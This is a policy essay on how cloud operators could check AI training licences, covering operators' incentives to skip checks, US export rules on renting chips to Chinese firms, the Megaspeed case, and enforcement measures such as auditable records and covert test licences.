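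The biggest difference from a border is that not every cloud customer needs a licence. Everyone who arrives at an international airport has to show a travel document, so a person without one stands out. A cloud customer could present no licence and claim that it wanted the chips for something that doesn't need one, such as running a finished model for its users.

To catch that customer, the operator has to recognise a large training run. *Governing Through the Cloud* says this is probably feasible with data that operators can already collect, but warns that customers might disguise their work or divide it among several operators. Forging a licence may be one of the less attractive ways to cheat, since it draws attention to the activity the developer needs permission for.

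### How the job differs from a border officer's

The passport figures below come from the record described so far, but the licence figures are guesses, because the number of licences would depend on a law that nobody has passed.

| | Passport at a border | AI licence at a cloud operator |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | About 160 states | Perhaps 5 to 20 regulators |
| Checkers | Many thousands of border desks | Perhaps a few dozen companies |
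| Documents | About a billion in circulation | Perhaps ten to several hundred issued a year |
| Time to decide | Seconds or minutes | Days or weeks |
| Result of a wrong refusal | A traveller detained or sent home | A delayed training run and idle chips |
| Other evidence | The printed page, the face, databases, an interview | Contracts, payment records, the company's history, the regulator |
| Who suffers from a forgery | Mainly the country that admits the traveller | The public, possibly in many countries |

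The number of licences depends mostly on where a law sets the threshold. If five companies each carried out two frontier runs a year, regulators would issue ten licences. A threshold of 10^24 operations would cover many more runs, because 1,000 chips at 40 per cent of full speed could reach it in about a month.

Large data centres could reach that threshold quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips. That many chips could perform 10^24 operations in three days. Most of these data centres do other work, and one company may own dozens of them, so far fewer operators than data centres would be checking licences.

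A cloud operator would check so few licences that it would avoid several of the difficulties border authorities had. If 2 per cent of genuine licences failed the check, an operator that handled all ten licences in a year would get a false alarm about once every five years. No queue would build up behind the customer, and the operator could give the job to one well-trained person.

The check would also be very cheap compared with the sale. At an invented rate of $2 per chip per hour, Northlight's booking is worth $96 million. If a specialist spent two days checking the licence at a cost of $2,000, that would be about 0.002 per cent of the booking's price.

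A wrong refusal would leave $960,000 worth of computing time unused for each day of delay, but the operator could usually correct the mistake. Northlight could ask its regulator for a corrected licence and start a few days late, which is tolerable for a run of 100 days. An operator can therefore refuse a customer whose licence it cannot verify more easily than a border officer can refuse a family waiting at the desk.

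An operator may care less about the signature because it has other evidence. A stranger with a forged licence would struggle to find $96 million, and a well-known developer would be unwise to forge one because the regulator could learn of the training run from the newspapers. An operator could argue, as American border officials did in 2014, that its other checks were good enough. Its case would be stronger than theirs, because it knows its large customers far better than a border officer knows a first-time visitor.

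The licences most likely to cause trouble are genuine ones that do not cover the job. A licence might have expired, allow only a smaller run, or belong to a related company. Its signature would still verify, so the operator would have to read the terms.

An operator also has less to fear from a mistake than a border authority does. A country that admits someone on a forged passport bears some of the consequences itself. An operator that hosts an unlicensed training run gets paid, while most of the danger falls on other people.

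### When skipping the check pays

Simple algebra shows when an operator would save money by not checking a licence. Let c be the cost of the check and q the chance that the licence is invalid. If the operator finds the licence invalid, it refuses the booking and loses a profit of R. If it skips the check and accepts an invalid licence, the regulator has a chance d of finding out, and the penalty is F.

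An operator that checks pays c every time and loses R whenever the licence is invalid, so its expected cost is c + qR. An operator that skips the check pays F only if the licence is invalid and the regulator finds out, so its expected cost is qdF. Skipping pays when

c + qR > qdF.

Suppose the check costs $2,000 and 1 licence in 100 is invalid. If the operator turned Northlight away, it might need three weeks to find another customer for the chips, so it would lose about $20 million. Suppose also that the regulator discovers half of the invalid licences that operators accept, and that the fine is $10 million.

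Checking then has an expected cost of $202,000, of which $2,000 is for the work and $200,000 is lost profit. Skipping the check has an expected cost of $50,000, so the operator would save $152,000 per booking by skipping it. Even if the check were free, the operator would still save $150,000. The fine would have to exceed $40.4 million for checking to be cheaper.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. Anything not mentioned in the first column stays as in the original example.

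| Assumption | Expected cost of checking | Expected cost of skipping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $202,000 | $50,000 | Skip |
| Fine of $50 million | $202,000 | $250,000 | Check |
| Fine of $50 million, but only a 10 per cent chance of discovery | $202,000 | $50,000 | Skip |
| Another customer ready within a day, so R is $1 million | $12,000 | $50,000 | Check |
| Fine of $50 million, but only 1 invalid licence in 10,000 | $4,000 | $2,500 | Skip |

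The fourth example suggests that operators would check more willingly when chips were scarce. An operator with a queue of customers would lose very little by turning one away. In a slump, when chips stand idle, the same operator would have a strong reason not to check.

The cost of the check matters again in the last example, because the operator spends $2,000 on each of 10,000 licences to find one bad one. Passport checks are similar. If an operator received only ten licences a year, it would see one invalid licence a decade even if 1 in 100 were invalid, and a manager could easily conclude that the checks were a waste of time.

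The profit at stake could be far greater than the profit on one booking. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over about a decade, an average of more than $50 billion a year, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. An operator that expected a share of such spending would be reluctant to offend the customer.

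However, the customer reportedly cannot cancel about 80 per cent of those commitments. If a non-cancellable contract made the developer responsible for having a valid licence, the operator might be able to refuse access and still collect its money. R would then be close to zero, and even a modest fine would make checking worthwhile. But a court might not enforce such a contract, since the developer would argue that it owed nothing for chips it could not use.

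### Operators that train their own models

The incentive to check honestly is weakest when the operator and the developer are the same company, as at Google. If its cloud division refused to serve its AI division, the company would lose whatever it expected to earn from the model. If that were $500 million and the other numbers stayed as in the original example, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion for an honest check to be in the company's financial interest.

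Discovery would probably be less likely too, because everyone who knew about the violation would work for the company that committed it, whereas an independent operator's staff do not work for the developer.

Close partnerships create a milder version of the same problem. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and warns of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the operator and developer are linked. It calls for more outside scrutiny in such cases and suggests a whistleblower scheme. It would also apply the rules to internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer.

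### What the sum leaves out

The model does not include reputation. An operator that hosted an unlicensed run might lose government contracts or frighten away other customers, which would have the same effect as a larger fine. But developers might also avoid an operator known for being strict. The Record reported that Amazon and other cloud companies fought an American plan to make them collect identifying information from users. Their opposition suggests that they expected to lose more than staff time.

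False alarms would also add to the cost. If 2 per cent of genuine licences failed the check and each failure delayed a booking by a day, the expected loss would be about $19,000 per booking. That is more than nine times the cost of the check, but much less than the profit lost by refusing an invalid licence.

Instead of a fine, the penalty could be the loss of the operator's own licence, as Trager and colleagues propose. If that would cost the operator $1 billion, checking would make financial sense even if the regulator discovered only about 1 in 50 violations. The threat might not be believable, though, because a government would hesitate to close a cloud company that hospitals and banks depend on.

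The model also holds the share of invalid licences fixed, but that share would depend on how carefully operators checked. If they all checked carefully, few developers would risk presenting an invalid licence. The checks would then seem to catch nothing, and some operators might drop them, which would make cheating attractive again.

An operator might find that a licence is invalid and accept the booking anyway. Laws often punish knowing violations more heavily, which gives operators a reason not to check. Under the American export rule, it is harder to claim ignorance. Jones Day explains that "knowledge" under that rule includes awareness of a high probability, and that a customer's refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign.

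### Asking the regulator instead

With so few licences, the operator could avoid most of the cryptography by checking licences with the regulator. Arcadia's regulator could keep an online register where the operator could look up a licence number to see the holder, the permitted scale and the expiry date. Britain already uses its own records to tell airlines whether a passenger has permission to travel.

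A register would be better than a signed file in two ways. It could show that the regulator had withdrawn a licence that morning, whereas news of a revoked passport certificate can take days to reach every border post. It could also record how much of the licence the developer had already used, which would stop Northlight from presenting the same file to three operators.

A telephone call could do the same job, as long as the operator found the number itself, because a forger could print a false number on the licence and have an accomplice answer. The operator would have to find the register's web address itself for the same reason. An operator that reached the genuine website would still rely on digital signatures, but its browser would verify them automatically and nobody at the company would have to collect certificates.

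A public register might reveal a developer's plans to its competitors. The regulator could deal with that by showing an entry only to someone who had the licence number. An operator with customers from 20 countries would also have to use 20 registers, perhaps in different languages, but that is a minor nuisance for a company that handles a few such bookings a year.

The signed file would still be useful as evidence. If the regulator later denied having approved the run, the operator could produce a document that only the regulator could have signed, whereas after a telephone call it would have only its own note of the conversation. But a regulator could email a signed confirmation after each enquiry, so the need for evidence does not justify building a worldwide directory of certificates.

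For a few large bookings, a good register would make the signature on the licence almost redundant. Neither way of checking would change the operator's incentives much, because most of the cost in the example came from losing the customer and hardly any from the checking itself.

Signatures would matter more if licences needed frequent renewal. *Keep the Future Human* describes permission that must be renewed after a certain amount of training. If each permission covered 1 per cent of a 100-day run, Northlight would need a new one every day. Ten such runs a year would require 1,000 permissions, so operators would want software to verify them.

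The chips could also do the checking, as some of the hardware proposals intend. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that this could work even on computers with no internet connection. A chip in such a computer cannot consult a register, so it would have to rely on a signature. The chip would also run the check even if the operator stood to lose a customer, although the operator would still have physical control of the chip and might try to tamper with it.

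## How cloud operators check their customers today

The closest evidence on how cloud operators would treat AI licences comes from governments' attempts, over several years, to make operators identify who rents their chips. The American government has tried hardest, first to stop foreign hackers from using American servers and later to keep advanced computing power away from Chinese companies.

### The identity rule that stalled

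Egan and Heim proposed bank-style identity checks in 2023, more than two years after the American government began considering something similar. A presidential order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying the foreign customers of American cloud companies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the country's export controls, published the draft three years later in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

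The draft would have required each company to set up a programme for identifying foreign customers, make sure its foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

BIS does not seem to have finalised the rule. The AGORA database of AI laws still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final version. Neither is an official record, but a binding rule on every large American cloud company would have been hard to miss. Opposition from Amazon and other cloud companies may have helped to stop it, though the change of president in January 2025 could explain the delay equally well.

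A more recent bill is much less demanding. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so an operator that wanted to keep a doubtful customer would face no penalty for not reporting it.

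Other governments' rules are no closer to a licence check. The European Union's AI Act places its duties for the largest models on the developers, not the companies that rent them chips. China's cybersecurity law requires users of many online services to register under their real names, which identifies a customer but does not show that anyone has approved its training run. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures would help a regulator count chips but not identify who was using them.

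### Renting the chips China could not buy

American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a rented chip never leaves the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice, which cloud companies relied on for years.

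In October 2023 BIS banned exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS did not say whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. In July 2026 the law firm Freshfields was still telling clients that American controls did not generally prohibit such rentals, though its *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) also warned of some risks.

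Some rentals did need a licence. According to Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, BIS warned in May 2025 that cloud services for Chinese AI models might need one if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also says its older rules applied when a Chinese company had more than half of a data centre's computing power.

A data centre with 50,000 chips could still have rented 24,000 of them to one Chinese company without crossing the halfway mark. That would have been enough for Northlight's imaginary training run, which needed 20,000.

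The rental business grew quickly in south-east Asia. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to customers in Singapore rose from 8 to 22 per cent in the years after the controls began, according to a JPMorgan report cited in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. This figure is only a rough sign of how much computing power the region had to rent, because a billing address doesn't show where the chips went.

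BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies from abroad has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable. Much of the industry openly broke the law for three years if BIS is right; otherwise, most operators had no duty to turn these customers away. Either way, those years show how operators behave under an unclear rule, and a licensing law could be much clearer.

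### What the new rule makes operators ask

The export rule of 19 November 2026 sets its threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. It applies to customers that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

At 40 per cent of full speed, 750 of these chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The export rule therefore makes operators investigate many customers who would be too small to need an AI licence, unless a licensing law set its threshold well below that number.

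An operator has to check more than the identity of the customer that signs the contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from a permitted country that trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. If a permitted customer changes owners or starts working for a restricted company, the operator may need a licence for chips it installed years ago. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

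The rule also makes chip suppliers check on operators. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the duty to investigate customers covers direct and indirect ownership. Suppliers are also supposed to obtain and keep records of a data centre's own customer checks, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

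The rule therefore fails closed, unlike most passport checks. The supplier would lose a sale by refusing, but when chips are scarce it can sell them to someone else. It also has less reason than the operator to protect a particular rental customer. The weakness is that a supplier has most influence when an operator is buying chips and much less once they are installed.

Katten, a law firm, advises data centres to screen customers and their owners, ask what they will use the chips for, and add up each customer group's computing power across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit a customer or cut it off. This is a careful law firm's advice, and two weeks after the rule took effect nobody could know how many clients were following it.

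Operators also have reason to wonder whether the rule will last. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access to chips. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law, and doubts that BIS has authority for everything in the rule. The House took up the bill on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) and passed it that month. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

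The rule's wording is also unclear. It exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do. But Katten noticed that the rule's introduction gives operators serving such systems only 90 days before they need a licence, so an operator could reasonably be unsure which passage to follow.

### Megaspeed and its largest customers

The best-documented case of restricted companies trying to rent chips involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power. By December 2025 this little-known firm had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in south-east Asia, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026).

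Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records showing $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. The total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it may count some of the money twice. About $300 million of the total came from agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia.

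Some of the largest deals were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 more. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. If these were the 72-chip systems that Megaspeed advertises, the second deal alone covered 31,680 chips, enough for a very large training run.

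Apex's owner was easy to identify. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) traced Apex to Alibaba Group through company records. Apex's registered address was a building that Alibaba leased. The records also showed that in June 2024 a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed pledged computer equipment to Apex as security for its obligations under a contract.

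Megaspeed pledged its equipment to the customer and accepted deposits of this size, so it almost certainly knew who the customer was. Better identity checks would therefore have changed little. The subsidiaries made the relationship harder for outsiders to see, but Megaspeed could see it and, on the common reading of the law at the time, could legally take the business.

It is less clear who used the computing power. Apex described its business as procurement, which suggests it might have been buying for others. According to Mint, the records do not identify the final users or show that Chinese companies logged in remotely or that any hardware went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. ABP Live reports that Nvidia's internal inquiry found no evidence of diversion.

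Less is known about other cases. According to NDTV Profit, the American government has alleged that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres. The allegation does not show what the data centres' operators knew about their customer, or whether anyone had asked about it.

Megaspeed may also be an unusual operator. Its purchases were so large that reporters and investigators noticed them, whereas a firm that rented out 1,000 chips might never attract attention. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may behave differently from Megaspeed, because they have large legal departments and many other customers to protect. But a big company could accept a restricted customer by mistake among its thousands of accounts, a problem that a firm with a few enormous contracts doesn't have.

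### What an operator can see

An operator can see who signed the contract, who is paying, how many chips they booked and for how long, as well as signs of a large training run. It is harder to find out about people the operator has no contract with. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists several questions about them that operators now have to ask, including who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether a middleman is training models for someone else.

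Suppose an operator rents 2,000 chips to an imaginary reseller called Halden, which rents 1,000 of them to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. The operator has now gone over the limit of 750 without dealing with the restricted customer, and it sees only Halden's booking. If it asks who is using the chips, Halden can give a false name, and the operator has no easy way to check it.

Halden's answer, like the certificate on a passport chip, comes from the party under examination, so it proves little by itself.

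A signed AI licence would help if Halden admitted that it had a customer, because the operator could verify the customer's licence without trusting Halden. The export rule has no comparable document, because nobody certifies that a company has no Chinese parent. The operator has to work this out from company registers, and may never be certain about a private firm in a secretive jurisdiction.

A customer can also hide the size of its work by dividing it up. A company that rented 700 chips at each of 30 unrelated data centres would have 21,000 chips, yet no single operator would exceed the export limit. Splitting up a training run this way would slow it down, because the chips constantly exchange data and would have to do so over long distances. The rule also adds together data centres that share work as a unified whole. But if the customer made the connections itself, each operator might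 still see only its own 700 chips. Someone who received reports from all 30 would be much more likely to spot the pattern.

The type of work can be just as hard to establish. An operator relying on the exemption for recommendation systems needs to be sure its customer is not also using the chips to train a model that generates text. The customer's description of the project is the easiest evidence to get and to falsify.

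Investigating a company's owners is in some ways harder than verifying a licence, because the investigator has to decide when to stop looking, whereas a signature either matches or doesn't. An operator that does poorly under the export rule might therefore check licences quite well. An operator can also know exactly who its customer is and still accept a booking without the required permission, if the booking is worth enough.

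### Investigations and supply cut-offs

The American government took at least 22 months to act against Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and the Justice Department later took over, according to ABP Live. Singapore's police opened their own investigation. On 23 November 2026 the United States blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex out of concern that they might divert computing equipment to unauthorised users. Even if the investigation began on the last day of 2024, a customer could have completed six consecutive 100-day training runs before the blacklisting.

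*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reported that police looked for Nvidia chips at the FBI's request and found none. Paper records were not enough to locate the chips. The empty racks suggest that nobody had installed the chips there, but don't show where the chips were. A regulator that relied on operators' reports of their own chips could also find chips missing, probably too late to prevent a training run.

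Unlike a fine, blacklisting can cut a company off from the American chips it needs to stay in business. The American government used it because it was worried about where the equipment might go, not to punish careless customer checks. There appears to be no public case of the government fining an operator for renting advanced chips to a restricted customer, which is unsurprising because lawyers disagreed about whether the rentals were illegal.

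Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell chips to customers who rent more than half of them to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC story reported by Mint. Operators that depend on Nvidia for chips therefore have a strong reason to know roughly what share of their business is Chinese. But the condition permits very large rentals, and Nvidia would have to rely mainly on what operators told it.

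Better evidence on operators' conduct may come early in 2027. Data centres that were already renting more than the permitted amount to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February, to obtain a licence to continue. An operator can apply, end the contract, or continue without a licence and risk being caught by BIS. If BIS published the number of applications, it would be a useful first measure, especially alongside an estimate of how many data centres should have applied.

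## Ways to make operators carry out licence checks

American sellers of radioactive material already check buyers' licences, much as cloud operators would have to under an AI licensing law. A buyer needs a government licence and shows the seller a copy. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how investigators set up shell companies and sent a forged licence to two sellers. Both sellers took the money and shipped the material, which the investigators refused on delivery.

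According to Physics Today, the rules require sellers to check with the regulator that a licence is real for larger quantities, but not for the amount the investigators ordered. By ordering twice, the investigators showed that a buyer might collect a larger quantity without anyone making that check.

Two purchases with forged licences don't show how often sellers would accept one, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had repeated warnings. *NRC's Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* mentions earlier GAO investigations of the commission's licensing in 2007 and 2015. In 2022 GAO told the commission to immediately require sellers to call to verify licences. The commissioners failed to agree on a rule in March 2024, and two years later they had taken no further action.

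Five measures could make the same failure less likely with AI licences. They would have to work alongside fines, because operators would still want to keep large customers.

### Deliver the certificates first

States issued e-passports for years before most borders had the certificates to verify them. An AI licensing scheme could distribute the certificates first. Before any regulator issued a licence, an international secretariat would send every operator a free, signed file containing all the regulators' certificates in a fixed format. Each operator would then verify a practice licence from each regulator and report the result. These tests would reveal encoding mistakes like those on passport chips before any training run depended on a real licence.

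The internet's managers do something similar. The domain name system turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and its top level has been signed since 2010. Computers called resolvers look up the addresses, and those that verify the signatures need the top-level key as a trust anchor. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) made a replacement key available more than two years before it was due to take over in October 2026.

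The managers can also check which resolvers are ready. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains that some resolvers' queries include the identifiers of the keys they trust. ICANN, which coordinates the system, found that more than 95 per cent of the resolvers reporting this way had accepted the new key. These signals can mislead, and Verisign (2026) recalls that they were noisy before the first replacement, which was delayed from October 2017 to 2018. But a secretariat with 30 operators could telephone the ones that had not replied.

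If licensing could not begin until every operator was ready, the slowest operator could delay all the others. The scheme should therefore require delivery to all operators, but let each one host licensed runs as soon as it passes the practice check. A late operator would then lose business without delaying its competitors.

According to ICAO, the passport directory began warning participants in May 2025 when their certificates and revocation lists were about to expire. An AI directory should send such warnings from the start. If regulators relied on online registers instead of signed files, the secretariat could deliver the registers' addresses in the same way.

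### Make the booking system ask for a licence

Staff at British ports may sometimes have switched off the reading of passport chips by accident. A cloud operator could avoid this by building the licence check into the software that assigns computer chips to customers. For requests above a set amount of computing power, the software would release no chips until it had verified a licence. Going ahead without one would require an override from a named senior manager outside the sales department, and the software would report the override to the regulator. In Britain, ports rarely deactivated chip reading once they needed the chief executive's approval to do so.

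The software would also have to keep checking after the run began, in case the regulator withdrew the licence. Otherwise an operator could keep using a licence it had lost, much as some American airport workers kept active security badges for months after the authorities issued notices that should have disqualified them. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) describes the audit, which covered about 20 airports.

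Customers who say they don't need a licence are harder to deal with. The software could ask for a licence whenever a booking was large enough to reach the licensing threshold, and require a signed declaration from any customer who claimed the work didn't need one. The operator would then check the declaration against the chips' activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested that software against customers who disguise their work.

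The operator owns the booking software, so it could remove the check. But that would take engineers and management approval, so the company could hardly claim afterwards that it had made a mistake. It would then risk a heavier penalty if the law punishes knowing violations more severely than accidental ones.

A stronger version would put the check in the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes storing the licensing authority's public key in memory that nobody can modify, a method like the one personal computers use to verify their start-up software. But Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Operators' billing records are usable now, so changing booking software is a much quicker way to start.

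### Keep records that inspectors can recheck

When officers at Portsmouth left passport chips unread, no record was kept of how many travellers passed through. Cloud operators should have to keep a record for every large booking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggests keeping records of when large-scale computing power is provided or refused, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators inspect the logs and how operators have set up their systems.

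For a licence check, the record could contain the licence, the certificate used to verify it, the result, the time and the name of whoever approved the booking. The operator would sign each record. Every evening it would send the regulator a hash of the day's records, which would reveal nothing about their contents. If somebody faked a record of a missed check shortly before an inspection, the records would no longer match the hash.

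Inspectors should start from the billing system, because a skipped check may leave no record. They would pick large bookings, ask for the licence-check record for each and repeat the signature calculation. They would not need to see the customer's code or data.

An operator helping a customer to cheat might also keep the booking out of the billing system, but it would still have to account for the chips and the electricity. At roughly 1 megawatt per 1,000 chips, Northlight's imaginary run of 20,000 chips for 100 days would use about 48,000 megawatt-hours. That would be hard to hide in a small data centre, but easier in one that used a gigawatt, where it would be only 2 per cent of the electricity used over those 100 days.

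### Test operators with invalid licences

Operators would seldom see an invalid licence, so their staff would have little practice in refusing one. Airport X-ray screeners have a similar problem. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that people detect fewer weapons when weapons are rare. Many airports therefore project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which also gives screeners feedback on their performance.

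A regulator could test whether operators check licences by sending them invalid ones. Some would be signed with a key that doesn't belong to any licensing authority. Others would be expired or revoked, or would be genuine but cover a smaller run than the one being booked. The test would end when the operator accepted or refused the booking, before it reserved any chips.

Government testers covertly tried to smuggle bomb parts through checkpoints at three American airports between late 2005 and autumn 2006, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Screeners Not Finding Most Fake Bombs* (2007). AviationPros' *Most fake bombs missed by screeners* (2007) reported that screeners missed about 75 per cent in some 70 tests at Los Angeles and 60 per cent in 75 tests at Chicago O'Hare, but only 20 per cent in 145 tests at San Francisco.

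San Francisco's screeners faced covert tests several times a day. According to AviationPros' *Tougher TSA bomb tests raise stakes for screeners* (2007), this result helped persuade the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to begin daily tests at every American checkpoint. The gap is too wide to be chance, but testing may not explain all of it, because San Francisco used a private screening company and O'Hare's checkpoints were so crowded and wide that supervisors could not watch their staff properly.

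Studies of shops give better evidence because they include comparison groups or repeated measurements. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers* (Feltmann, Gripenberg and Elgán, 2022) followed 257 outlets around Stockholm. In some municipalities, officials sent young-looking 18-year-olds to buy cigarettes without identification and then discussed the result with the shop. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of shops refusing to sell rose from 70.4 to 95.8 per cent in those municipalities and from 80.9 to 85.2 per cent in the others. The officials could not penalise shops on the basis of these tests.

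The tested shops started behind the others, so they had more room to improve, and the researchers moved two municipalities between groups based on whether each had carried out the tests. Even so, the tested shops finished well ahead.

The effect of enforcement checks may not last. *Preventing youth access to alcohol* (2005) tracked 942 bars, restaurants and shops in 20 cities in the American Midwest for four years. A check immediately made a business 17 per cent less likely to sell alcohol to someone who looked under age. In shops the effect disappeared within three months, while in bars and restaurants it shrank to about 8 per cent. Businesses that were not themselves checked changed little.

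If cloud operators behaved like these shops, a regulator would have to test each of them every few months, and could not rely on one operator's embarrassment to make the others more careful. A warning alone might achieve nothing. *A mystery-shopping study to test enforcement of minimum legal purchasing age* found that telling Lithuanian store chains that tests were coming made no significant difference. Feedback seems to help more. *Effectiveness of a Community-Based Intervention to Increase Supermarket Vendors’ Compliance* cites research in which shop owners who received their own results by letter improved more than those who did not.

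A cloud operator has lawyers and far more time to check a customer than a shop assistant does, but it also has much more to lose by refusing one. The shop studies are therefore better evidence that testing reduces carelessness than that it would stop an operator from giving in to a valuable client.

Regulators should publish each operator's test results, because secret results are easy to ignore. GAO's *Aviation Security* concluded that TSA had improved its covert tests but still needed to deal with the weaknesses they exposed. More recently, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the homeland security secretary restricted one finding about airport checkpoints to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. Nearly five months after the full report, the auditors had still not received the required response from the agency responsible for fixing the problem.

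A dishonest developer could also use published test results to choose which operator to approach. The regulator can reduce that danger by giving the operator 60 days to correct the fault, retesting, and then publishing both results.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an operator called Kestrel handles 40 licensed bookings a year and skips the check on one in ten, at random. The chance that it checks all of n test licences is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2 per cent for 28 tests and 4.7 per cent for 29, so the regulator needs 29 tests to have at least a 95 per cent chance of catching Kestrel skipping a check.

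Inspecting the records takes less work, because there are only 40 bookings to choose from and four of them lack a check. The table shows how many tests or records are needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one skipped check.

| Share of checks skipped | Test licences needed | Records needed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 in 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 21 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 31 |

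Sending Kestrel 29 test licences in a year would be impractical, because they would make up 42 per cent of all the licences it received and its staff would soon expect a test every time. Six a year is more realistic, but that gives only a 47 per cent chance of catching Kestrel within the year, and reaching 29 would take nearly five years. Inspectors could read all 40 records in a few days and find all four gaps.

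The test licences are still useful because they show what Kestrel does when a check fails. If only 1 real licence in 100 is invalid, a year's records will probably contain no example of this. If Kestrel went ahead with half of the invalid licences it received, five tests would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing the problem.

These calculations assume that Kestrel skips checks at random. If it skips them only for its biggest customer, a stranger's test licence will never reveal the problem, and inspectors have to look at that customer's bookings. A stranger who tried to book $96 million of computing time would also arouse suspicion. The regulator could instead ask an established developer to submit an invalid licence with its next genuine booking and produce the valid one afterwards. When the operator and the developer are the same company, nobody can pose as a customer, so outside inspectors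 have to check the records.

### Decide in advance what happens when a check fails

ICAO lets each state decide what to do when a passport fails the signature check, and in practice a border officer often makes the decision while travellers wait. An AI licensing law could set the response in advance by forbidding operators to start a new run until the licence check succeeds.

A strict rule gives people a reason to prepare. For example, ICANN warned network managers that if their resolvers verified signatures but did not have the new key on 11 October 2026, their users would be unable to look up any addresses.

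It also needs somebody to sort out innocent failures, just as an automated gate needs a staffed desk nearby. Regulators could jointly run a 24-hour help desk, required to settle each case within four hours. Its staff would deal with problems such as an expired certificate or a misspelt company name, and send the operator a signed confirmation if the licence was genuine.

Shorter delays would make the rule much cheaper. A four-hour delay would waste $160,000 of Northlight's computing time, a sixth of the cost of losing a whole day.

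An operator should let a training run already under way continue while the help desk investigates a technical fault, but stop it if the regulator revokes the licence. Developers routinely save their progress during training, so they could later resume a run that was stopped by mistake.

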